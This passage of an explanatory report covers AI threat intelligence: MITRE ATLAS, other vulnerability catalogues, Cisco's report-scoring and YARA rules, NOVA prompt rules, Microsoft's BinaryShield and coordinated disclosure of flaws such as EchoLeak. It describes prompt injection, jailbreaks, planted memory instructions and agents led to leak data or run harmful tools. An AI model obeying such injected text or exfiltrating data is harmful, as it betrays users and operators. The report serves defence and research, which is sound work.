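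A list of techniques leaves out much of what determines the risk, so readers also need the case study's descriptions and the original report. In the Slack case, the attacker needed an account in the same workspace, and the user had to ask for the key and then click. Slack first replied that members could find messages in public channels by design. It later released a patch and reported no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' data.

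### How an outsider submits an entry

A researcher who wants to add a case study must supply the same information, with a technique for every step. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* includes a schema that defines the fields in a case-study file, so software can check a draft for missing fields. The researcher can submit the case study through the project's website or public code repository, and MITRE decides whether to include it. According to MITRE ATLAS, the September 2025 release contained a user-submitted case study.

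Sometimes an attack fits no existing technique and leads to a new one. In November 2025 Microsoft described SesameOp, malware that received commands through an OpenAI service so that its traffic looked like ordinary use of AI. The AI-agent security company Zenity helped turn this into an ATLAS case study. The case led MITRE to create a technique called AI Service API on 24 December 2025, 51 days after Microsoft's report.

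### Growth since 2021

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

The number of case studies rose from 15 in October 2021 to 33 in September 2025. MITRE numbers them from zero, and the SesameOp case study is AML.CS0042, so there were about 43 by early 2026 if MITRE had not removed any.

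By these counts, the number of techniques grew by 53% in the ten months to July 2026, but the real increase was probably smaller. In the July file, 73 techniques have creation dates of 30 September 2025 or earlier, so the official count of 66 may leave out the seven that MITRE added that month. Growth from 73 to 101 would be 38%.

Growth in a catalogue does not measure growth in attacks, because some new entries describe old methods and others divide an existing technique into narrower ones. In July 2026, for example, MITRE split the poisoning of agents' tools into three sub-techniques, according to whether the attacker alters a tool's description, its code or its replies.

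### What the maturity grades show

Of the 101 techniques in the July 2026 file, 5 are Feasible, 51 are Demonstrated and 45 are Realized. Of the 77 sub-techniques, 13 are Feasible, 41 are Demonstrated and 23 are Realized. MITRE also marks the kind of system each technique applies to, and the grades differ considerably between kinds of system.

| Where MITRE says the technique applies | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized | Share Realized |
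|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only generative or agentic AI | 2 | 25 | 7 | 21% |
| Only "Enterprise" (mostly ordinary company systems and accounts) | 0 | 15 | 17 | 53% |
| Older predictive AI, or several kinds of system | 3 | 11 | 21 | 60% |
| All techniques | 5 | 51 | 45 | 45% |

Nearly half of the techniques in ATLAS are Realized, but this does not mean that criminals already use half of the known attacks on language models. Only about one in five of the techniques specific to generative or agentic AI are Realized. These account for seven of the 45 Realized techniques and include prompt injection, jailbreaking and the use of an agent's tools to steal or destroy data. The other 38 include registering accounts and buying servers, which attackers did long before language models existed.

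ATLAS rates five techniques and 13 sub-techniques as Feasible, meaning that they have worked only in research. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* found 2,521 distinct attacks in research papers. The two projects divide attacks differently, so the ratio means little, but ATLAS evidently does not list everything that works in a laboratory. A team that wants the earliest possible warning therefore still has to read papers.

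Some grades are wrong by MITRE's own definitions. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted person's voice or face, is graded Feasible. Yet its entry cites ten records in the AI Incident Database, including one of a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. MITRE may have based the grade on ATLAS case studies alone. A user who filters out Feasible techniques as immature would miss this well-documented form of fraud.

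### Changes in 2026

In 2026, ATLAS moved to monthly releases and gained a filter for maturity grades. Cunningham and Dotter credit much of the recent work to Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Sixteen organisations contributed, including Microsoft, Siemens, Verizon, five banks and several security companies. The project helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

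It also helped produce the first Rapid Response Report, a shorter analysis that MITRE can publish soon after a major event. That report was probably the investigation of OpenClaw, the personal assistant that MemGhost later attacked. MITRE (2026) analysed OpenClaw incidents reported by security researchers and others, matched them to ATLAS techniques and identified mitigations.

*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped the order of attack steps to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. For instance, if several attacks need an agent to run a tool without asking, one confirmation step could stop them all. But a technique may appear in many reports only because researchers like to test it, so the analysis is better at showing where a defence would help than which attack is most likely.

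MITRE created seven techniques and sub-techniques in the last days of January 2026 and published the OpenClaw report on 9 February. It now classes five of them as Demonstrated and two as Realized. The seven include installing a poisoned tool and using a victim's own AI agent to receive an attacker's orders. Their timing and subjects suggest that at least some came out of the OpenClaw investigation.

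Zenity worked with MITRE on the agent techniques in the September 2025 release and contributed five more to the first update of 2026. Of those five, AI Service API and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation are Realized. Two are Demonstrated: AI Agent Clickbait, which tricks an agent into clicking or copying something harmful, and the use of an agent's tools to collect passwords. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning is Feasible.

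### Other open catalogues

ATLAS is organised by technique, which suits a team that wants to know how an attack works. Other catalogues are useful for different questions and accept different kinds of evidence.

| Catalogue | Purpose | What gets in | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Describe how attackers work and how to stop them | Techniques and case studies that MITRE accepts | A research result, a realistic demonstration or a real attack |
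| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Record ways in which models, datasets and AI systems fail | Security flaws, but also bias and poor performance, after review by editors | A documented example of the failure |
| AI Incident Database | Record harm from AI, so that people can avoid repeating it | Events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did | A public account, such as a news story |
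| OWASP's threat-intelligence initiative and round-ups | Produce guidance and summarise notable events | Incidents and exploits that the volunteers select | Published accounts |
| 0DIN (Mozilla) | Pay researchers to find new flaws in generative AI | New attacks within the programme's scope | An attack that 0DIN's staff can reproduce |

AVID, which belongs to the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, keeps two kinds of record. A "vulnerability" describes a general kind of failure, and a "report" documents one example of it. ATLAS similarly separates techniques from case studies, but AVID's records don't require an attacker. A hiring model that rates women lower than men could have an entry in AVID but would not belong in ATLAS.

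The AI Incident Database deliberately accepts allegations. Several titles that ATLAS cites begin with "Reported", "Alleged" or "Purportedly", because the editors often cannot confirm that AI generated a voice or video. This policy is sensible for a record of incidents, since a strict standard of proof would exclude many cases of harm. But analysts who copy an incident into a threat report should keep those qualifiers.

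OWASP's *AI Threat Intelligence and Response* initiative holds an open weekly meeting, and much of its work concerns how attackers use AI, for example to make deepfakes or write exploits automatically. Its round-up for the second quarter of 2025 covers four months, March to June, and states that it is not exhaustive. A rise in the number of entries could therefore reflect what the volunteers chose to include as well as a rise in attacks.

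Of these catalogues, 0DIN comes closest to providing early warnings, because it pays for attacks that are not yet public. The public learns about them later and in less detail, because the developers need time to respond. A programme that pays for flaws in models is also likely to receive many jailbreaks and fewer attacks on a particular company's product.

The Slack case shows how these rules affect what each catalogue includes. It belongs in ATLAS because it is a realistic demonstration, and it could also fit in AVID. The AI Incident Database could reasonably leave it out because nobody is known to have suffered harm. 0DIN would have had to receive it before PromptArmor published. An attack may therefore be missing from a catalogue because it falls outside that catalogue's scope. PromptIntel collects individual malicious prompts, a smaller unit than any of the five records.

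### Shared names and free access

The best argument for open catalogues is that they give techniques shared names. One jailbreak method appeared under 29 names in the papers that *Talk is (Not) Cheap* examined. If two companies label their reports AML.T0051.001, each knows the other means indirect injection, even if one writes in Japanese and the other in German. The number also stays the same when the name changes. For example, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation but kept its number.

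Other projects can reuse ATLAS data. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* notes that ATLAS is available in STIX, a standard format that security programs can load. A data file from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, contains ATLAS techniques for MISP, a free program for sharing threat information. That file uses wording that MITRE has since changed, so a company relying on a copy needs to check which release it came from.

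Shared numbers help only within one catalogue. ATLAS has one entry for deepfake phishing, but ten of the incidents that entry cites have their own entries in the AI Incident Database, so adding the two catalogues' totals would be meaningless. Entries also overlap within ATLAS. It lists extracting a model's hidden instructions as Feasible, but lists a very similar sub-technique, discovering those instructions, as Demonstrated.

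Free access matters most to small companies that cannot afford a commercial intelligence service. Attackers can read the catalogues too, but they would learn little from an entry like LLM Prompt Injection that they could not find in a news article. The risk is greater where a catalogue links to working code or complete prompts.

### Scrutiny and vendor influence

Anyone can check MITRE's work because the data file is public. The July 2026 file contains some mistakes. An entry about stolen web session cookies cites AML.T0103 for the theft itself, but that number belongs to Deploy AI Agent, and the correct one is AML.T0113. The same entry is marked only for predictive AI, although its text discusses chat histories and AI agents.

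Many people may not check a catalogue even when it is open. At the end of March 2026, the project's code repository had four open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms. This could mean that users find few errors, that MITRE fixes them quickly or that people report them elsewhere. At least some errors were published in the July file.

A more serious concern is who decides what goes into a catalogue. Contributors write about attacks they know, and companies that sell protection have the staff and the motive to contribute. Zenity tells security managers that buyers increasingly ask whether a product's detections correspond to ATLAS techniques. A vendor that helps write the list can therefore benefit when customers use it as a checklist.

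The evidence from ATLAS does not suggest that Zenity invented threats to sell its product. Two of its five techniques have a grade that requires evidence of real attacks, and SesameOp came from Microsoft's research. Bias is more likely to affect which threats are missing. A threat may go unproposed if no vendor sells a product for it, or if it mainly affects people who never contribute. A company cannot find these gaps by reading the catalogue, so it should begin with a list of what its own assistant can read and do, and use ATLAS to add to it.

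### Delay

Readers can estimate how long ATLAS took to list some of the attacks discussed earlier from the creation dates in the data file, though MITRE may have released an entry slightly after its creation date.

| Attack | Earlier public description | ATLAS entry created | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders sent to malware through an AI service | November 2025 (Microsoft) | December 2025 | 51 days |
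| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 (Greshake and colleagues) | October 2023 | 8 months |
| Jailbreaks | January 2023 or before (the date of the earliest "Do Anything Now" post that Shen and colleagues collected) | October 2023 | At least 9 months |
| Injected text that copies itself to other assistants | February 2023 (Greshake and colleagues) | March 2025 | 25 months |
| Instructions planted in an assistant's memory | February 2023 (Greshake and colleagues) | September 2025 | 31 months |

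These five examples show that an important technique could be public for two years before it had its own entry, though they were hand-picked and can't give an average. The Slack case must have entered ATLAS more than a year after PromptArmor described the attack, because its number is higher than any in the September 2025 release.

Monthly releases shorten the wait between MITRE's decision to add an attack and its publication, but they don't make anyone notice or submit an attack sooner. For the most recent attacks, the company with the email assistant should follow the original researchers and use ATLAS to see how a new report relates to older ones. Some delay is worthwhile if MITRE uses it to check the evidence, since a mistaken entry can spread to every product that imports the file.

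### Entries without tested defences

ATLAS links its techniques to mitigations, but a link does not show that a mitigation works. The entry for limiting the public release of technical information, for example, describes the measure and the stage of development at which to apply it, but contains no test results.

ATT&CK offers defenders more help with detection than ATLAS does. In October 2026, MITRE counted 703 detection strategies for company networks in ATT&CK. The published outline of the ATLAS data includes tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, but nothing equivalent to detection strategies. Part of the reason is that prompt injection has no reliable signature that a catalogue could supply.

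MITRE has started to address the problem through emulation, in which defenders safely imitate a known attack to see whether their protection works. Cunningham and Dotter describe instructions and code for testing prompt injection against a company's chatbot, with a choice of models. As of May 2026, the code had not yet been publicly released. Such tests would help the company with the email assistant more than a longer list of mitigations would, because whether a defence works depends largely on the company's own tools and permissions.

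## How a report is ranked and turned into a detection rule

Before a reported attack can be blocked, someone has to decide whether the report matters, work out how software could recognise the attack, and get the result to the systems under threat. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how a team at the technology company Cisco does this for its guardrails, the software that checks what goes into and comes out of customers' models. They assume that attackers can get past any detector under some conditions, and cite research in which inserting odd characters defeated well-known guardrails, in some cases every time. They therefore concentrate on updating their detectors quickly.

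### Collecting and scoring reports

Each night, Cisco's software gathers the past day's preprints from three fields of computer science, along with material from security blogs, vulnerability databases and threat-intelligence companies. Analysts can add other reports by hand, which could include posts from forums where people share attack prompts.

The software compares each report with the team's "priority intelligence requirements", a scored list of the models and attack techniques that matter most to Cisco. Indirect prompt injection ranks high on this list because attackers use it and could do a lot of damage with it. The team reviews the list regularly and can add temporary entries for 30, 60 or 90 days. Each report then gets a priority score:

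P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

- T is the average priority of the attack techniques in the report.
- M is the average priority of the models or applications that the attack affects.
- S is the credibility of the source.
- E stands for ease of implementation. It combines how easily and how probably attackers would use the method with two practical points for defenders: whether a text-matching rule could catch it, and whether data or code is available for training a detector.

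The weights add up to 3, so the final score runs from 0 to 5, like each of its parts. Two invented reports show how the scoring works. In one, a forum user posts a simple template that makes a leading model ignore its rules. In the other, a preprint describes an attack on the same model that needs heavy computation.

| | Forum template | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Technique (T) | 4 | 3 |
| Model (M) | 5 | 5 |
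| Source (S) | 2 | 1 |
| Ease (E) | 5 | 1 |
| Calculation | (4 + 2.5 + 2 + 2.5) / 3 | (3 + 2.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 |
| Priority (P) | 3.67 | 2.33 |

Reports above a threshold go to an analyst, and the software archives the rest. Swanda and colleagues do not publish the threshold, but if it were 3, the analyst would see the template and not the preprint. Putting the template first is sensible because anyone can paste it into a chat window, while few people can run the preprint's computation. Ease of implementation accounts for half of the gap between the two scores.

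### Why the earliest warnings score low

Cisco gives preprints a low credibility score because nobody has peer-reviewed them and some are theoretical. Each point of credibility changes the priority by 0.33, so a preprint with a credibility score of 1 has a priority 1.33 lower than an otherwise identical report from a source with a score of 5. Swanda and colleagues call the technique the primary factor, but their formula gives the source equal weight.

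The formula also puts new techniques at a disadvantage, because a technique that is not on Cisco's list gets the lowest possible score for T. Suppose the formula had existed when Greshake and colleagues published their preprint on indirect injection in February 2023. With M = 5, S = 1 and E = 5, the paper would have had a priority of 2.00 with the technique unlisted (T = 0), compared with 3.67 with it listed at T = 5. Under a threshold of 3, the paper would have gone to the archive instead of an analyst until the technique was well known.

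If analysts happen to notice the report, they can correct such mistakes by adding it by hand and changing the list. A team that copies the formula could also put every unlisted technique in a separate queue.

The team would first have to settle what T covers. The paper defines it as the average priority of the affected models and techniques, although M already covers the models. A later passage treats T as techniques only, so the definition may be a mistake. If the definition is correct, the forum template's T is the average of 4 and 5, and its priority rises from 3.67 to 3.83. The preprint's priority rises from 2.33 to 2.67. The order stays the same, but a report near the threshold could cross it.

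An attack also gets a higher priority score if Cisco can easily write a rule against it, and a lower one if nobody knows how to detect it. This helps analysts decide what to work on next, but managers should not read the score as a measure of risk.

### From an analyst's queue to a working rule

When an analyst opens the report on the forum template, a language model drafts a summary of how the attack works, which models it affects, how often it reportedly succeeds and how software might detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the original for accuracy, and also because the original may contain an injection that could have altered the summary. The analyst also checks whether an existing rule catches the attack.

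If none does, the analyst writes a rule for YARA, a program that malware researchers use to recognise files by patterns in their contents. A rule can combine words and more flexible text patterns with "and", "or" and "not". The rule for the forum template might require one distinctive phrase and any two of four others, so it would still match if a user changed a few words.

Cisco then runs the rule on every prompt in its database to see which harmless ones it would block. If the results look right, the team moves the rule to a test environment, then gradually releases it to customers. The team keeps earlier versions available so it can revert immediately.

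This caution is necessary because attacks are rare. An assistant might receive a million messages a day, 100 of them attacks. A detector that catches 90 of those attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or about 11 for every attack it catches.

### Training data for a detection model

A text-matching rule catches the template and close variants of it. To recognise looser variations, Cisco trains a detection model, which takes longer. A program produces many examples by applying the new technique to a list of harmful requests, without waiting for real attacks. The program can also spread an attack over several turns of a conversation.

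The model also needs harmless examples, and the share of them with wrong labels must not exceed the false-alarm rate that the team is aiming for. Otherwise, the team can neither train nor test the detector properly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports 54 jailbreaks in a public collection of chatbot conversations that it used as harmless examples. That is about 0.3% of roughly 19,700 prompts, three times the false-alarm rate in the example above.

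Cisco first runs a new model in "shadow mode", where it classifies customers' prompts without blocking any. The whole release takes several days to several weeks, and the YARA rule provides some protection in the meantime.

Retraining works best when attacks change gradually. *JailbreaksOverTime* finds that jailbreaks usually do, but predicts that its continuously retrained detector would perform poorly against an entirely new technique. It therefore adds a second detector that looks for violations of the model's safety policy, however the attacker words the prompt. This second detector was less accurate on familiar attacks.

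Swanda and colleagues write that use by customers has validated their platform, but they publish no detection rate, false-alarm rate or time from report to rule. The time is the most serious omission because the system is designed for speed. Vigil, an earlier open-source detector by Swanda, also uses YARA rules. An outside study, *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), compared it with two similar tools, LLM Guard and Rebuff, but comparing detectors does not test how well Cisco collects and ranks reports. *Rapid Response* (2024) offers a suitable design for testing the later stages. It shows a defence a few examples of a jailbreak strategy, then measures how well the defence stops that strategy and variants it has not seen.

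### Prompts as indicators

Cisco's rules protect its own customers. Other companies can benefit from one team's discovery only if there is a common way to record it. Security researcher Thomas Roccia proposed "indicators of prompt compromise", patterns in a prompt that suggest an attempt to exploit or misuse a model. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) explains his four categories.

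| Category | What it covers | A possible case with the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt manipulation | Injections, jailbreaks and hidden instructions | An incoming email contains invisible instructions |
| Abuse of legitimate functions | Harmful use of something the model is supposed to do | An employee has the assistant write scam emails |
| Suspicious patterns | Reused templates, repeated phrases and disguised characters | Forty strangers send emails with the same odd paragraph |
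| Abnormal outputs | Replies that suggest an attack has worked | The assistant includes a password in a reply |

The last category concerns what the model produces, so it does not quite fit the definition. The second includes people who use a model to attack someone else, in which case the model may be working as its developer intended. A company that wants to protect its assistant will need to filter out many such records.

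The threat-intelligence software company dogesec recommends storing a prompt separately from the judgement about it, because the same prompt can be harmless in one context and an attack in another. The judgement can include a confidence level and an ATLAS technique as a label, and analysts can revise it as they learn more without changing the record of the prompt.

### Why an exact sentence is a poor rule

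In dogesec's initial design, each indicator contained a pattern in the STIX exchange format that matched one exact sentence, so it would miss any paraphrase. Suppose a company stores the harmless instruction "Reply only with the word APPROVED." The table shows how three kinds of rule would handle that sentence and some other texts. The results in the last column are expected, not measured.

| Text on a web page | Exact sentence | Keyword "approved" | Comparison of meaning |
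|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only with the word APPROVED. | Match | Match | Match |
| Your whole answer should be the single word APPROVED. | No match | Match | Probable match |
| Respond with one word saying that the request has passed. | No match | No match | Probable match |
| The council approved the budget on Tuesday. | No match | False alarm | Probably no match |

Even a missing full stop would defeat the exact pattern. Keyword rules do better, but only on vocabulary that their author expected. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) tested a set of keyword rules on 50 harmful requests from a public collection that the author had not seen, and they caught none. The requests were in plain prose, while the rules matched typical jailbreak phrases. The test therefore does not show that the rules miss jailbreaks, but it does show that they cannot be relied on to catch harmful requests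 in general.

In a follow-up article, dogesec abandoned exact matching of prompts. It now uses STIX only to transport a rule and leaves the matching to other software. A connector from Filigran, which makes the threat intelligence platform OpenCTI, still creates an exact-match indicator for every prompt it imports and adds a more flexible rule if one exists. Companies that use the connector should check which kinds they have received.

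### NOVA rules and the PromptIntel database

The more flexible rules are for NOVA, an open-source program by Roccia. A rule can look for suspicious prompts in three ways:

- It can search for keywords or text patterns, as YARA does.
- It can compare the meaning of the prompt with that of a reference sentence, and count a match if the similarity reaches a set threshold.
- It can put a question to a language model, such as whether the prompt asks for code that would let a stranger control a computer.

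The last line of the rule sets how to combine the results. A prompt must match several checks if they are joined with "and", while one match is enough with "or", which catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

This choice can undo the advantage of comparing meaning. dogesec argues that NOVA rules still work when attackers reword a prompt, and gives an example of a rule against requests for remote-control code. That rule requires the word "socket", two further keyword matches, and a match based on either meaning or the language model's judgement. A request that clearly describes the same program without using the word "socket" would not match. The keywords probably help to limit false alarms, but they also let through the kind of paraphrase that NOVA is supposed to catch.

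The example comes from PromptIntel, Roccia's public database of hostile prompts. Each record can hold the prompt, its author and date, a severity rating, the affected model, a NOVA rule and the fingerprints of related malware. The example record dates from November 2025 and lists six malicious files. It has no suggested countermeasures, and no user had rated it at the time of dogesec's article. The threat's severity is "high" in the rule but "medium" in the record. Dogesec's conversion uses the average user rating as the confidence level, so an unrated record gets a confidence of zero. A program could wrongly treat that zero as a judgement that the rule is worthless.

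Some rules describe prompts that their author never saw. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025), a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Roccia discusses four cases of criminal misuse that Anthropic had reported without publishing the prompts. He used AI models to help work out what the criminals might have typed, then wrote rules to detect it. He describes these prompts as mainly assumptions. Such rules may find similar requests, but a match does not link anyone to the original criminals.

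The Nova Hunting project publishes its rules for anyone to use, and at least one outside program, skill-veil, loads them when a user installs it. This shows that other developers find the format practical, but it doesn't measure the rules' accuracy. Roccia and dogesec argue from the design and give no detection or false-alarm rates, so a company should test each rule on its own past messages before letting it block anything.

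### How BinaryShield shares a warning without the prompt

Guesswork is sometimes necessary because the real prompts are users' private text. Even a single company may be unable to pass them from one of its services to another. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, propose a way round this. All three work at Microsoft, which runs separate AI services for businesses, consumers and developers under different privacy rules. Their system sends a fingerprint of the attack prompt in place of the text:

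1. One service's existing defences flag a suspicious prompt. BinaryShield replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with general labels such as "[PERSON]".
2. A language model converts the remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers like those PrompTrend uses to compare the meanings of prompts. In the main tests the list had 768 numbers.
3. The system keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 for a positive number and 0 for any other. For example, 0.31, −0.12, 0.05 and −0.44 become 1010.
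4. It flips some of these bits at random, so 1010 might become 1000. The chance of a flip is 1 / (e^α + 1), where α is a setting that the company chooses. A low α means more noise and more privacy.
5. The service sends the result to the other services, which have made fingerprints of their own past prompts in the same way. They count the positions in which two fingerprints differ. If the number is below a threshold, they treat the prompts as related, and they report back only how many matches they found.

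Two random fingerprints of 768 bits differ in about 384 places. In one of the tests, the best threshold was 276.

The design also includes details such as the region and the tools the assistant used, but the researchers could not test these because no public data on them exists. The process also starts only after a service has detected an attack. In a side experiment, Microsoft's detection tools flagged 80.4% of 500 known attack prompts, so about one in five would have produced no warning.

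### What BinaryShield's tests measured

The researchers took jailbreaks from the collection by Shen and colleagues and had GPT-4o reword them. They then tested whether BinaryShield could tell pairs of related attacks from pairs of unrelated harmless prompts, with α set to 2. They compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older method of finding near-duplicate web pages.

BinaryShield and SimHash were both almost perfect when up to ten words were changed. When GPT-4o paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94 and SimHash 0.77, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of related pairs a method finds, which was 95% for BinaryShield, with the share of its reported matches that are correct, which was 92%.

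The 92% would be lower in practice because half of the pairs in this test were attacks, a higher share than in real traffic. BinaryShield wrongly matched about 8% of the harmless pairs. At that rate, one search through 100,000 harmless prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. The real number could be smaller, because attack prompts may resemble harmless ones less than harmless prompts resemble each other. A stricter threshold would also reduce false matches but would miss more attacks.

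In a second experiment, closer to real use, the researchers hid reworded attacks among ordinary conversations, 100,000 entries in all, and searched for them with the original attacks. BinaryShield ranked the correct entry first in 79.2% of searches and among the top five in 92.9%. Full embeddings without privacy protection reached 85.3% and 96.5%, but took 38 times as long to search. However, every search had a correct entry to find. A service that had never received the attack would still get the five closest entries, and the experiment does not show how its analysts would know that all five were harmless.

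All these tests used English prompts that were either public or artificially reworded, not records from Microsoft's services. The builders designed and ran the tests themselves.

### What a fingerprint gives away

More noise protects users better but makes the fingerprints less useful. The table shows how often BinaryShield ranked the correct entry first among 50,000.

| Setting (α) | Chance that a bit flips | Correct entry ranked first |
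|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 14.2% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 44.1% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 72.6% |
| Full embedding, no protection | None | 86.0% |

At α = 2, the setting in the main tests, about 12% of the bits flip. Gill and colleagues consider values of 2 to 2.5 reasonable for sharing within one organisation. They describe the protection as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from published data, but α sets that limit only for each bit separately. At α = 2, one bit can shift the odds between two possible prompts by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. These factors multiply across bits, so if the original fingerprints of two prompts differ in ten places, the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million. For all 768 bits, the limit is so high that it guarantees almost no privacy.

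Someone who receives a fingerprint and suspects what the user wrote can test the guess by fingerprinting it and comparing the two fingerprints. No setting can prevent this while keeping the system useful, because its purpose is to recognise similar prompts. The danger is greatest for users whose harmless messages a detector flagged by mistake.

Recovering a prompt without a guess is harder. Nobody has shown that it is possible with BinaryShield's fingerprints, but it is possible with full embeddings. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) reconstructed 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones word for word, ignoring capital letters, from the embeddings of one OpenAI model. Their texts were 60 to 80 characters long, much shorter than many jailbreaks.

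BinaryShield discards most of the information in those embeddings, which should make reconstruction much more difficult. Gill and colleagues write that the added noise makes it "practically impossible", but acknowledge that they did not test any reconstruction attack. Other research gives reasons to doubt their claim. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) found that rounding the numbers in an embedding partly protects the text but leaves some sensitive information behind, and warned that an attacker could train a program on rounded embeddings. This rounding was far milder than BinaryShield's reduction to single bits. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a program that tries to remove added noise before reconstructing the text. Before a company shares fingerprints externally, it should have an independent team attack them with programs trained specifically for BinaryShield.

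## Reporting a flaw to the developer

A filter can block some attempts to exploit a flaw, but only someone who controls the product can remove the flaw itself. Finders therefore often tell the developer before anyone else. This practice, coordinated disclosure, has five steps:

1. The finder privately sends the developer a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it.
2. The developer confirms the flaw by repeating the attack, then works out which products it affects and how serious it is.
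3. The developer fixes the flaw, and the finder ideally checks the fix.
4. The two sides agree on a publication date. The finder may set a deadline so that the developer can't put off the fix forever, and may extend it if the work proves difficult.
5. The developer publishes an advisory, often with a CVE number, so that security teams everywhere can refer to the same vulnerability. The finder can then publish a technical account.

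Some developers also pay finders a reward, known as a bug bounty.

### EchoLeak from report to publication

EchoLeak, the attack that used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, went through all five steps. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). The table combines her account with the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025).

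| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim builds a working attack and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the number CVE-2025-32711 |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
| May | Microsoft discovers further problems related to the flaw and deploys a fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes its advisory and Aim publishes its research |
| 14 June | The US cybersecurity agency CISA records no exploitation of the flaw |

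The final fix came between three and five months after the report, since these accounts give only the month of each. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, considered the process very slow. He told Goldman that Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them.

Aim held back its research until Microsoft had finished, and hoped that other vendors with similar flaws "will wake up" when they read it. Until then, Aim gave those vendors no warning, although Gruss believed the attack could apply to other companies' agents. The delay probably harmed them less than it would have if the technique had been entirely new. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison calls the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products.

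Reddy and Gujral conclude that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. This is plausible because Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim published it and knew of no affected customers. But nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the flaw independently.

### Flaws that appear only some of the time

Because a model's responses vary, a developer may need many attempts to confirm a flaw. Suppose an attack on the email assistant works 15% of the time. If the developer tries it five times, there is a 44% chance (0.85⁵) that every attempt fails, and the developer may wrongly reject the report.

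Checking a fix takes even more attempts. If the attack fails 20 times in a row after the fix, the developer can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 14%, which may be barely lower than before. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that finders state how often the unwanted output appears.

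The developer also has to test the right system. People can use Anthropic's Claude through its website, a programming interface or other companies' products, and each route may offer several versions and modes. During the research for FLARE-AI, developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, means of access and user's location. Most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

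Someone outside the company who finds a flaw in its email assistant may not know which model the assistant uses. The company can supply this information if it records the model version and settings with every request.

### Disagreement over what counts as a flaw

Developers also differ in what they accept. Google divides attacks that use prompts into four categories, but its vulnerability programme covers only three and sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere. OpenAI has several reporting channels, and Longpre and colleagues found that more than one may cover the same problem. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the same report could therefore be valid at one company and sent to the wrong channel at another.

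People who agree that a flaw exists may still disagree about its severity. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). According to GCVE's record, both considered it an easy remote attack that required no account or user action and could expose confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the effects reached beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some information. A company that fixes critical flaws first would have given EchoLeak higher priority if it used Microsoft's score.

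A developer may also decide that a product is working as intended, as Slack first did when PromptArmor reported the attack on Slack AI. Elad Meged of Novee Security had a similar disagreement with OpenAI over its coding agent, Codex. He found that one stage of an automated job could leave instructions in a shared workspace, and a later stage with more permissions would treat them as trusted.

The Thai Red Cross security bulletin *Claude Code และ Gemini CLI มีช่องโหว่ที่ทำให้ GitHub Issue สามารถเข้าถึงความลับของ CI Workflow ได้* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not assign a CVE number or release a new product version to fix the problem. According to Novee, OpenAI considered the sandbox, which limits what the agent can do, to be working correctly. However, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that OpenAI split the workflow into isolated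 jobs and that vendors had patched all the flaws.

Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI changed its own workflow but not the product. Any company with a similar workflow would then have to make the same change itself, and without an advisory it might never learn that it should.

### Claude Code Action and the moving boundary

Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on software projects on GitHub. The agent may read a stranger's bug report before any person does, and it may have access to the project's passwords and keys. This makes it an obvious target for indirect prompt injection.

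In January 2026 the security researcher RyotaK reported a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code action that could have let an attacker alter the action and so reach the thousands of projects that use it. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days, continued to strengthen the product through the spring, and paid RyotaK $4,800.

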